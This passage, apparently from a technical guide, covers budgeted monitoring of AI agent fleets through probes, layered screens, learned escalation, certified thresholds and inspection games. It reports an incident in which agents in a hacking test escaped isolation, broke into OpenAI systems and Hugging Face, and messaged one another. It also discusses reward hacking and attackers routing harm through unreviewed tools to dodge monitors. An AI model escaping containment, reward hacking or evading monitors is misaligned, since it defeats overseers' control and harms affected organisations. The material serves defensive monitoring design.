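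False alarm rates per call and per session are easy to confuse. Each call is another chance for a false alarm, so if errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.44% of calls will flag about 5.6% of harmless 13-call sessions. On the same assumption, Claude Code's fast filter, which wrongly flags 8.5% of calls, would flag about two thirds of such sessions, and the full pipeline would flag about 5%.

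### Probes as screens

A probe can screen an action without reading its text at all. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*.

To train one, a defender records activations from sessions labelled harmful or harmless, then fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful sessions score higher. Sessions that score above a cutoff go to the next monitor.

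Probes take little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 100 billion multiplications to process it. A probe that reads 10,000 activations adds 10,000 more, or one ten-millionth of the total. This makes *c*₁ in the cost formula close to zero, so nearly the whole budget can go to reviewing what the probe escalates. A probe can also score a tool call as soon as the agent has written it, before the call runs, so it adds almost no delay to the calls it clears. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, which the company running the model has but customers who reach it over the internet usually don't.

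In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a paper on using probes for screening. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* covers probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the researchers had to change how the probe combines its scores across tokens. Pairing a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy for the cost. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, classifiers that need little compute screen all conversations and escalate suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system also uses probes. It needed 40 times less compute than a large classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

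Both companies built these systems to stop users from misusing a model, not to catch an agent's own mistakes. A probe can pick up a request for help with a weapon because its topic differs from ordinary conversation, but topic doesn't distinguish an agent that deletes colleagues' branches from one that deletes its own branches. Long inputs are also a more serious problem for agents, whose sessions may run to hundreds of calls.

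Some newer probes monitor the model's own conduct. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. A model reward hacks when it earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by finding the answers to a test. Goodfire found a clear signal in the activations that accompanies this behaviour. Reward hacking is closer to overeagerness, where the agent may register that it is going beyond its task. The approach is less promising for honest mistakes, because if an agent wrongly takes a shared branch for its own, its activations may look just like those of an agent that is right.

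### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI uses activation probes as the bottom layer of the system that monitors its own models inside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI described three more automated layers above the probes: a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, and are meant to intervene before an incident grows.

Using several layers means that only a few actions need the most expensive checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of four layers passes on a tenth of the harmless actions it receives. Of 100,000 harmless actions a day, 10,000 reach the second layer, 1,000 the third and 100 the fourth, and people see only 10. An investigation at the fourth layer can then cost 1,000 times as much as a probe at the first, and the two layers will cost about the same in total. But each layer also misses some harmful actions, which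 lowers overall recall. If each layer catches 95% of the harmful actions it receives, the four together catch 81%, and at 90% each they catch only 66%.

Later layers can meet that standard more easily because they have more time and information for each case. The probes need the cutoff that escalates most readily, since later layers never see the actions the probes clear. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and has people attack the system to find its weaknesses. Random audits of cleared actions are the usual way to estimate what a screen misses.

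In August 2026, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If probes used almost no compute and each review used as much as the action it judged, that overhead would cover reviewing one action in five. If each review used five times as much, it would cover one in 25.

### An incident outside the monitors' coverage

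The expansion followed an incident in which the monitors were not running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company was testing several models' hacking ability on computers it had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were looking for ways to pass the test.

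OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They covered many of its large training runs and what OpenAI calls "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. They didn't cover these tests, and neither did Codex's automatic reviewer or the safety classifiers OpenAI applies to its public products. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the security alert that led OpenAI to the activity came eight days later.

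A monitor's recall applies only to the activity it covers, so the share of all harm that it catches is

share of harm in covered activity × recall.

Activity that the monitors don't cover is often riskier than average because it tends to lack other safeguards too. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software in this kind of test could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The July tests had neither those protections nor the monitors.

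Suppose a fleet of agents makes a tenth of its calls in unmonitored tests, where harmful calls are ten times as common as elsewhere. The tests then contain 53% of all harmful calls, and a monitor with 80% recall on everything else catches 38% of the total. Perfecting that monitor would raise the figure to 47%. Leaving it as it is and adding a monitor with 50% recall to the tests would raise the figure to 64%. A defender should therefore list the places where agents run, and check that each is monitored, before tuning a monitor.

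OpenAI later ran its monitors on records of the incident. It concluded that the chain-of-thought system it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the sessions it was given. These results support the view that coverage was the main problem, but they probably overstate how well the monitors would have done, because OpenAI improved one monitor's recall during the investigation on the same kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A fairer test would use incidents that nobody had studied while building the monitor, and would also count false alarms on ordinary work.

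An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairing the affected system. People are the last stage of the cascade, so a warning that never reaches someone who can stop the agents has the same result as the screen missing the action.

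OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The most severe alerts now go to staff who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, agents could keep running while an alert was unresolved. The new rule will stop some harmless work when investigations take too long, so it is practical only if the earlier stages keep severe false alarms rare. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically, in which case no one could correct a false alarm before the work stopped.

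## Learning which actions to escalate and staying within budget

The screens described so far escalate the actions that look most harmful. A defender can instead escalate the actions the screen is least certain about, or those where a second opinion is most likely to improve the outcome. With any of these approaches, the number of escalations has to fit the budget.

### Suspicion, uncertainty and benefit

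Suppose three calls are waiting, the defender can review only one, and a screen estimates their chances of harm at 2%, 50% and 97%. The best choice depends on what happens to the calls that nobody reviews. If the screen blocks every call it rates at 50% or more, its decisions on the three calls have a 2%, 50% and 3% chance of being wrong, so the defender should review the middle call. If unreviewed calls run, as in the invented fleet, the defender should review the call with a 97% chance of harm.

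McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used uncertainty to choose which texts to escalate. They trained probes to recognise texts in which a mistake could do serious harm, ranked the texts by probe score, and sent those closest to the median to a language model. They averaged the probe's and model's scores for these texts and kept the probe's score for the rest. When they sent 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters, the combination did about as well as that model reading every text. They also tried sending the highest-scoring texts, but the median rule gave the most consistent results.

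That rule suits their data, in which half the texts are high-stakes, so the median score falls roughly where the two kinds meet. In a fleet where one call in 1,000 is harmful, the median call is almost certainly harmless. The screen from the previous section escalates 8.6% of calls and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewing the tenth of calls with the highest scores would therefore catch at least 90% of the harmful calls, while reviewing the tenth closest to the median would catch at most 10%, because the screen clears all of those. McKenzie and colleagues advise against the median rule in a real deployment, where a high score is meant to trigger a closer look.

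Escalating the actions the screen is least certain about also fails to account for how good the reviewer is. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, found that a first model's confidence can be a poor guide when the second model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs, when the labels are unreliable, or when the data have changed since training. A fleet's reviewer might be excellent at judging shell commands but no better than the screen at spotting confidential details in an email. Reviewing every uncertain email would then use up reviews without making the decisions more accurate. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) proposed dividing human effort by estimating, for each case, how likely the algorithm is to be wrong and how likely a person is to be wrong after a given amount of effort.

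### Predicting the benefit of a second opinion

Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the method by Pona and colleagues, uses a separate probe to predict how much a second opinion would help. The probe estimates the delegation value of each case:

*v* = expert's probability for the true label − safety probe's probability for the true label.

The expert here is a larger language model. The value ranges from −1, when the expert would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, to +1, when it would correct a confident mistake.

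Two of the paper's cases show how delegation value differs from uncertainty. Both come from batches of 128 texts with a 20% budget, which allows 25 expert calls per batch. In one, a medical assistant receives a report on a wrist scan, and the true label is low-stakes. The probe gave a 5% chance of high stakes, so it gave the correct label 95%. The expert was almost certain that the stakes were high, so *v* = 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The probe's score was the 24th closest to the median, so uncertainty routing called the expert. Averaging the two scores, 0.05 and 1.00, gives about 0.53, which turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. The delegation-value probe predicted −0.66, well below the threshold of 0.39, so the system kept the original verdict without calling the expert.

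In the other case, a user asks a chatbot how to damage someone's car and gets an answer. The true label is high-stakes. The safety probe gave that label a probability near 0 and the expert gave it one near 1, so *v* = 1 − 0 = +1. Because the probe was confidently wrong, the text ranked only 100th for uncertainty, and uncertainty routing did not send it to the expert, but routing by the delegation-value probe did.

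Nobody knows the true label when an action arrives, so the second probe has to predict *v* from the model's activations. To train it, Pona and colleagues ran the safety probe and the expert on 1,380 labelled texts and calculated *v* for each. The predictions are rough (for the stronger expert, their rank correlation with the true values was 0.33), but they still improved the choice of texts. At a 35% budget, the method beat uncertainty routing by 2.8 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so a 4.0-point gain means that four more pairs in every hundred are in the right order.

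Nearly all of this gain came from the new signal. Ranking whole batches by predicted delegation value, without the rest of the method, raised AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by the same 2.8. The full method helped even more when the expert was worse than the probe on average, raising AUROC by 4.4 points and accuracy by 6.6. There, it called the expert on at most about 35% of texts, even when the budget allowed 80%, because more calls would have made the verdicts worse.

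It is unclear how much of this applies to agents. The data were chats, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and conversations involving tools, each with one label for the whole text. The task was to recognise high stakes, not to decide whether a pending action is harmful. The tool conversations are closest to an agent's work, and the expert added least on them, with an average *v* of 0.09 compared with 0.24 for the chats. At a 20% budget, uncertainty routing still sent 35% of the tool conversations to the expert, while the delegation-value probe sent 7.5%.

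Half of the texts in each set were high-stakes, which also made training easier. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, 1,380 calls picked at random would contain about 1.4 harmful ones on average. A defender would have to add past incidents or simulated attacks to have enough harmful examples for training.

Delegation value also treats a corrected false alarm as being worth as much as a corrected miss. When harm is rare, nearly all the corrections would be of false alarms. A defender can put the losses back in:

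benefit of a review = *p* × *L* × (*r* − *r*₀) + (1 − *p*) × *F* × (*f*₀ − *f*).

Here *r* and *f* are the reviewer's recall and false positive rate on this kind of action, *r*₀ and *f*₀ are the same rates for the screen acting alone, and *F* is the loss from blocking a harmless action. If *L* and *F* are both 1, the formula gives the average delegation value. If the screen never blocks anything itself, *r*₀ and *f*₀ are zero, and the benefit is *p* × *L* × *r* minus the loss from the reviewer's false alarms. This is the ranking rule used earlier, so a defender who already ranks actions by harm prevented needs a learned model mainly to estimate *r*, the hardest factor to guess.

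### Letting a model rewrite the selection rules

A learned probe needs access to the agent's activations. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system from Purdue University that uses the session's text instead. A gate selects pending actions using fixed rules, and an auditor, which is a language model, judges them. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

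Another language model, the optimiser, writes the rules. It starts with one rule, which selects every action that can change something or send information out, and a generic prompt for the auditor. In each round it sees how often each rule fired, along with examples of harmful sessions that the system missed and harmless ones that it flagged. It then proposes new rules and a new prompt. The system keeps them only if they raise

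*J* = recall − false positive rate − *λ* × *C* / *C*₀,

where *C* is the number of tokens the audits use per session, *C*₀ is the number at the start, and *λ* is 0.1. With this weight, halving the starting cost is worth five percentage points of recall.

After five rounds on 80 sessions, recall on those sessions had risen from 47.5% to 95.0%, and *J* from 0.325 to 0.829. Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on 149 sessions, 81 of them unsafe, from workplace tasks not used in the optimisation.

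| Set-up | Unsafe sessions detected | Safe sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate kept about nine tenths of full auditing's detections with less than a third of the audits. Detection rose from 37.0% with the untuned gate to 72.8% with the tuned one, but much of that rise probably came from a better prompt rather than better rules. The untuned system used the generic prompt, and it detected fewer than half as many unsafe sessions as full auditing while auditing 81% as many actions. Missing a fifth of the actions can hardly explain that gap. The paper doesn't specify which prompt the full audit used, so the comparison with full auditing may also mix the effects of the prompt and the rules.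 Running the tuned prompt with the untuned gate would separate them.

Full auditing caught ten unsafe sessions that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action: a software upgrade, a call made through Python, a final report and two browser clicks. The log recorded the clicked buttons only by number, so no rule could have matched on what the agent was clicking. In the other five, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently to flag the session. Better rules could therefore have recovered at most half of these misses.

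The system flags a session after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Full auditing provides more chances to reach three. When Zhang and colleagues counted only "malicious" verdicts, the gate's disadvantage disappeared: the tuned gate detected 63.0% of unsafe sessions and full auditing detected 61.7%. A defender who adds a gate should reconsider such counting rules, because three "suspicious" verdicts are much harder to reach with two or three audits than with eight.

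In 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections, the auditor's provider refused to process the session because of its content, and the researchers counted the refusal as a flag even though the auditor had made no judgement. Without these detections, the gate's recall could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as a flag is a safe policy, but the provider could change its filters at any time, which would change the recall.

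The false positive rate is uncertain too. The tuned system flagged 8 of 33 safe sessions (24.2%) on a separate validation set, up from 12.1% before tuning, but only 4 of 68 (5.9%) in the final test. Most of the validation tasks also appeared in the training data, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for the higher validation rate. Both samples are small, and combining them gives a rate of about 12%, a more cautious figure to plan with than 5.9%.

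A defender needs to adjust the objective before using it on ordinary traffic, because *J* gives equal weight to recall and the false positive rate. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, missing one harmful session lowers *J* by as much as 999 false alarms do. A defender who considers a miss only 100 times as bad as a false alarm should multiply the false positive rate by about ten. With that weight, the validation results would count as a decline, even though recall rose from 31.7% to 78.0%.

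The tuned gate selected 29% as many actions for review as full auditing did. At that rate, the fleet would need about 29,000 reviews a day. However, more than half of the test sessions were unsafe, so ordinary work should trigger fewer rules. In two simulated systems of cooperating agents, the gate fired only once across 20 harmless sessions, although those sessions included few legitimate actions that looked sensitive.

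### Predicting risk several steps ahead

The methods so far judge the action that is about to run. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, tried to predict danger earlier by training a small network that updates a summary of the session with every call. For each proposed call, the network predicts the state the session would be in afterwards, then estimates the risk that the call is harmful and the risk that the session is heading towards harm.

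To teach the network the second kind of risk, the researchers gave the steps before each harmful action a target score of

exp(−(*d* − 1) / 1.5),

where *d* is the number of steps left before the harm. The target is 1 for the step just before, 0.51 for two steps before, 0.26 for three and zero for anything earlier. DreamGuard blocks a call when the immediate risk is high, holds it when the combined risk is high, and otherwise lets it pass. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, so checking the fleet's 100,000 calls would take about 42 minutes of computing.

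Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on sessions from SafetyDrift, a data set by Dhodapkar and Pishori. On other SafetyDrift sessions, DreamGuard intervened before the harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that mostly contains immediate dangers, it intervened before the harmful action in 34.8% of unsafe sessions.

The SafetyDrift result may partly reflect the data. DreamGuard's early interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the harm, although it was trained to recognise harm only three steps ahead. The type of task alone identifies 97% of the violations in SafetyDrift, so the network may have learned which tasks usually end badly instead of how danger develops.

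An early warning is also hard to review, because the reviewer may find nothing wrong with the current call. A defender could use the warning to escalate more of the session's later calls and let the reviewer decide which ones to block.

### Picking from a batch or setting a threshold

Once the defender has a score, the simplest way to stay within budget is to collect a batch of actions, rank them and review the top *k*. This never exceeds the budget, and it works well for late reviews, which can wait until the end of the day. It works less well for advance reviews because agents have to wait for the batch to fill. The fleet makes about 70 calls a minute, so the first agent in a batch of 128 waits nearly two minutes.

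A fixed quota is also inflexible. With a 10% budget, each batch of 128 calls gets about 13 reviews. If one batch contains 20 dangerous calls and the next contains none, seven dangerous calls go unreviewed in the first batch while 13 reviews are spent on harmless calls in the second.

With a threshold, the system immediately escalates any call whose score exceeds a set value. It therefore reviews more calls in dangerous hours than in quiet ones, but the total can exceed the budget.

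Deciding immediately whether to review each call loses little value when the budget allows many reviews. In a similar task, the multiple-choice secretary problem, someone sees *n* items in random order and must accept or reject each on sight, keeping at most *k*. The best possible method gets about 1 − 1/√*k* of the value attainable by seeing every item first, according to *Optimal Algorithms for Free Order Multiple-Choice Secretary* (2022). That is 90% for 100 reviews and 99% for 10,000. *Random-Order Models* (2020) describes a simple method that comes close when *k* is large, which is to let an initial stretch of items pass and set the threshold from their scores. A fleet's defender can use yesterday's calls as the initial stretch. Both results assume that items arrive in random order, but real calls often arrive in bursts.

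The defender should keep the threshold separate from the model that produces the scores. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) warns against training a model to make the escalation decision directly, because the model would then need retraining whenever the price of help changed. With a separate threshold, the defender only has to recalculate the threshold when the budget changes, and can still read the score in the logs.

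### Certifying a threshold

A threshold that escalated 9.8% of last week's calls may escalate 10.3% of next week's, even if nothing about the work has changed. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes how to choose a threshold with a known chance of exceeding the target escalation rate, and Pona and colleagues use this method to set their threshold.

The defender takes a calibration sample, say 1,000 past calls, and counts how many each candidate threshold would escalate. For each threshold, the defender assumes that the true escalation rate is 10% and calculates the chance of seeing so few escalations. This chance is the p-value. For 80 escalations it is the probability that a binomial variable with 1,000 trials and a 10% success rate is 80 or less:

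P(*X* ≤ 80) ≈ 0.02.

A defender who accepts a 10% chance of error certifies a threshold if its p-value is 0.10 or less. The defender tests thresholds from strictest to least strict and stops at the first one that fails.

| Threshold | Calls escalated, of 1,000 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41 | below 0.001 | Certified |
| 0.8 | 62 | below 0.001 | Certified |
| 0.7 | 80 | 0.02 | Certified |
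| 0.6 | 93 | 0.25 | Not certified, stop |

The defender uses a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 escalated 93 actions, which is less than 10% of the sample. But if the true escalation rate were 10%, a sample of this size would still produce 93 or fewer escalations a quarter of the time, so the evidence that the true rate is below 10% is too weak.

The fixed order matters because each extra test gives an unsuitable threshold another chance to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. With 20 unsuitable thresholds and a 10% chance of error on each, the chance of certifying at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the defender tests in order and stops at the first failure, an unsuitable threshold can be certified only if the first unsuitable one passes, and the chance of that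 is at most 10%.

This caution leaves some of the budget unused. A threshold that escalates 8% of the fleet's calls uses 8,000 of the 10,000 reviews. A larger sample narrows the gap. With 10,000 calibration calls, a threshold passes with up to about 960 escalations, or 9.6%. A large sample is practical because the defender needs only the screen's scores, not labels or reviews.

Pona and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting their test data 500 times. With a 30% budget and a 10% allowance for error, the certified threshold exceeded the budget in 8.6% of the trials with the stronger expert. They also used the method to guarantee accuracy, which does require labels. When they required at least 80% accuracy, the certified thresholds fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data. The certified thresholds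 required more expert calls, on 45% of texts instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials the method could not certify any threshold.

### Calls from the same session

The calculation assumes that the calibration calls are independent, but calls from the same session tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 calls came from 25 sessions of 40 calls each, and the screen escalated every call in two sessions and none in the others. That is still 80 escalations, but the sample is effectively 25 sessions, two of which were escalated. If a tenth of all sessions were escalated this way, a sample of 25 would include two or fewer of them 54% of the time, so the sample can't rule out a true escalation rate of 10%. Drawing the 1,000 calls at random from a month of traffic avoids most of this problem.

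Random sampling isn't enough when earlier decisions affect later scores. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor for agents that schedule maintenance from machine sensor readings. It compares each new prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions that it accepted. If it wrongly rejects a prediction, it may also reject later ones because it is still comparing them with outdated predictions. On one data set, a threshold they set reading by reading, with a 5% target, escalated 14.0% of normal readings. When they instead set the threshold by running the monitor on each machine's whole history, it escalated 2.7% across all their test data.

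A coding agent can produce the same effect when it retries a blocked call in a different form. The defender should therefore replay or run whole sessions with the screen switched on, and treat each session as one observation. Arunkumar and colleagues' method needs at least 19 histories for a 5% target and nine for a 10% target. It controls only the average, so a single unusual session can still escalate far more.

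If an escalation sends the whole session to a person, the relevant rate is the share of sessions with at least one escalated call. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LEASH*, where a small model can hand a computer task to a larger one. A single score above the threshold triggers a handover, so they set the threshold using each task's highest score. If they had used the scores of individual steps, too many tasks would be handed over, because every step is another chance to exceed the threshold. Lin and colleagues also set DreamGuard's thresholds using each session's highest score.

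### Tied scores and bursts

Many screens produce only a few different scores. Suppose a language model rates calls from 0 to 10, and 6% of the fleet's calls score 7 or more while another 9% score exactly 6. Escalating calls that score at least 7 takes 6,000 reviews a day, and escalating those that score at least 6 takes 15,000, so no threshold gives 10,000. Writing "above 6" instead of "at least 6" in the code changes the workload by 9,000 reviews a day.

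The defender can save the other 4,000 reviews for something else, or use them on a random 44% of the calls that score 6. A better option is to start with the tied calls that could do the most damage. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) orders candidates by score divided by cost, then by score, and finally by identification number. The last rule makes results easy to reproduce, but in a monitor it would leave the same kinds of calls unreviewed every day, so it is safer to break any remaining ties at random.

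Bursts are a greater threat to the budget. Suppose the screen's threshold escalates 8% of ordinary calls, and one day a team's database migration accounts for 10,000 of the fleet's 100,000 calls. If the screen escalates 40% of the migration's calls, that day's escalations include 4,000 from the migration and 7,200 from ordinary calls, for a total of 11,200. With a budget of 10,000 reviews, the last 1,200 escalated calls go unreviewed.

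If the reviews run out with a tenth of the day's calls left, about 100 irreversible or external actions go unreviewed. Reviewing them would have prevented 40 units of loss, while using the same 100 reviews on shell commands would prevent at most 2.4 units. The defender should therefore reserve enough reviews for the most dangerous tier before giving any to the others.

For the rest, an allowance that refills during the day limits how many reviews one burst can use. The fleet's budget allows about 417 reviews an hour. If unused reviews carry over up to a limit of 2,000, a burst can use at most about 2,400 in its first hour, and more reviews become available after that.

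The threshold can also rise as the budget shrinks. Di and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an agent has to remember instructions, such as releasing an order once it passes inspection, but can check the outside world only a limited number of times. They trained one policy on the best schedules they could find with hindsight, so it learned when to save a check for later. With budgets of about 5% to 10% of the possible checks, it scored around two F1 points higher than the best fixed schedule. It could also match that schedule with 16% to 33% fewer checks. With larger budgets, judging each check on its own worked well. The fleet can review 10% of its calls, so saving some reviews for later is probably worthwhile.

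A threshold that rises automatically is dangerous because an attack or a faulty update that makes many calls look harmful will raise it just when more reviews are needed. The defender should limit how far the threshold can move without a person's approval and treat a sudden rise in high scores as an alert.

### When the agents' work changes

A certified threshold holds only while new calls resemble the calibration sample. Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard on SafetyDrift and then on three other benchmarks without changing its thresholds. The share of safe sessions with a false alarm was 3.7% on SafetyDrift and 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on the others, with the highest rate on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. An increase as large as AgentDojo's, about eightfold, would raise the fleet's escalations from 8,000 a day to more than 60,000.

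The defender can notice such a change without labels by tracking the escalation rate for each tool and team. If calls were independent, chance would typically move the fleet's daily total of 8,000 by only about 90. Real totals vary more because calls cluster in sessions, so the variation in previous weeks is a better baseline.

A falling rate also deserves attention. The work may have become safer, but agents may also have started using a new tool that the screen doesn't recognise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the calibration whenever the agent, its tools, its environment, the monitor's instructions or the mix of cases changes. For the fleet, this would mean scoring a fresh sample after each model update, before the new version handles all the traffic.

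### When reviews run out

Even a well-chosen threshold will sometimes escalate more actions than the reviewer can handle. The defender then has to hold the action until the reviewer is free, let it run and review it later, or stop the session. The right choice depends mainly on how much of the damage could be undone.

| Kind of action | When no review is available | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or external actions | Hold, and stop the session if nobody reviews the action by a deadline | A late review recovers almost nothing |
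| Shell commands and web requests | Queue if a sandbox or backup allows recovery, otherwise hold | The damage may or may not be reversible |
| Edits inside the project | Queue, with a deadline before the next release | Version control keeps the earlier version |
| Reads and searches | Run without review | The expected loss is very small |

A queue helps only if the shortage of review capacity is temporary. If 500 escalated calls arrive each hour and the reviewer handles 417, the queue grows by 83 an hour. After eight hours, 664 calls are waiting and a new one waits about 95 minutes for review. By then the team may have released a faulty edit. The defender should review the most dangerous calls first and hold new ones once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the damage.

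The same rules should cover a reviewer that fails to answer. In the Purdue study, the provider refused 4.3% of the tuned gate's audit requests. If the system treats a missing answer as approval, these calls run without review.

If escalation can hold an action or stop a session, an attacker can interrupt useful work by triggering escalations on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a separate possible goal for an attacker. Stopping a session once it reaches a set number of reviews prevents one compromised agent from using up the whole fleet's review budget.

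For every call, the system should record the score, the threshold in force, the number of reviews remaining and the rule that decided the outcome. Otherwise, a call that ran because no reviewer was free looks the same in the logs as one that a reviewer approved. The defender would then overestimate how much the monitor had checked, and might train the next gate on unreviewed calls as if they had been approved.

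## Setting review rates when someone avoids the reviewed tools

The fleet's ranked plan covers the two riskiest tiers and leaves project edits unreviewed, so an opponent can use project edits to cause harm. The review rates therefore influence where the harm happens, which makes the problem a game in the mathematical sense, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### Inspection, security and audit games

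Inspection games grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a version with more periods than inspections, in which the other side can count the inspector's visits and cheats in at most one period.

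Suppose there are two days and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if a violation goes undetected and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the day, the violator should wait. Half the time, the inspector comes on the first day, so the violator can safely commit a violation on the second and gain 1. The other half of the time, the violator knows the inspector will come on the second day and does nothing. The violator therefore gains 1/2 on average by waiting.

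The inspector does better by coming on the first day with a probability of only 1/3. The violator then gains an average of 1/3 by waiting and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by cheating on the first day. In general, an opponent who can tell when the reviews have run out will wait for that moment, so the defender has to hold some back.

Von Stengel extends the game to several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material. The inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations have already succeeded. This helps because an inspector who skipped a period usually doesn't know what happened in it. The result assumes that an inspection never misses a violation and that catching one ends the game, and a fleet's defender can't count on either.

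An inspector can also gain by announcing a random schedule and sticking to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who does this can get the other side to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain.

Security games apply the same idea to a defender with many targets and few guards. The defender commits to a chance of guarding each target, and the attacker observes these chances and picks the best target. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes a system that Los Angeles International Airport has used since August 2007 to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Jain, Pita and colleagues, 2009) addresses the much larger problem of assigning air marshals when US airlines fly 27,000 domestic flights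 a day. It points out that a predictable schedule hurts the defender, while a credible random one helps.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees had a good reason to open patients' records, and chooses how often to audit each kind of access and how heavily to punish the violations it finds. A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows for several auditors, each able to check only some targets. The auditors can include software that analyses logs, so the game fits a fleet of agents monitored by both AI models and people.

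### What an attacker can expect from each tier

To apply these models, the defender needs to estimate reachable harm, the worst damage a determined opponent could do through a given kind of action. It can be much larger than the average accidental loss. In the fleet, an accidental bad edit causes a loss of 2 units, but deliberately hiding a weakness in the login code could do far more damage. Suppose reachable harm is 5 units for reads and searches, 20 for edits, 40 for shell commands and web requests, and 50 for irreversible or external actions.

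Suppose also that the attacker knows the review rates, makes one harmful call, and achieves nothing if the monitor flags it. With recall *r*, coverage *x*ₜ and reachable harm *H*ₜ in tier *t*,

attacker's payoff = (1 − *r* *x*ₜ) × *H*ₜ.

If the defender reviews a random 10% of every tier, the attacker does best with an irreversible or external action, which yields (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) × 50 = 46. Under the ranked plan, the same action yields only 0.2 × 50 = 10, and a shell command or web request yields 8. But an edit yields the full 20 because nobody reviews it, so an attacker who avoids the reviewed tools gets twice as much as one who goes for the largest reachable harm.

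### Lowering the highest payoff

The attacker will use whichever tier has the highest payoff, so only reviews in that tier reduce the damage. If one tier has a higher payoff than the others, the defender can improve the plan by moving a few reviews to it from another tier. This stops working when several tiers tie for the highest payoff and no reviews remain in the lower-payoff tiers, or when the defender already reviews everything in the top tier.

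Jain and colleagues turn this into a method for computing the rates. The method raises coverage of the most attractive target until that target is only as attractive as the second. It then raises coverage of both until they are only as attractive as the third, and so on until the budget runs out.

| Reviews used | Irreversible or external actions | Shell commands and web requests | Edits | Attacker's best payoff |
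|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 250 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| 6,375 | 75% | 62.5% | 0% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 81% | 70% | 15% | 17.7 |

The last row comes from solving for the payoff *V* at which the three tiers tie and the reviews add up to the budget. A tier needs coverage of (1 − *V*/*H*)/*r* to bring its payoff down to *V*, so

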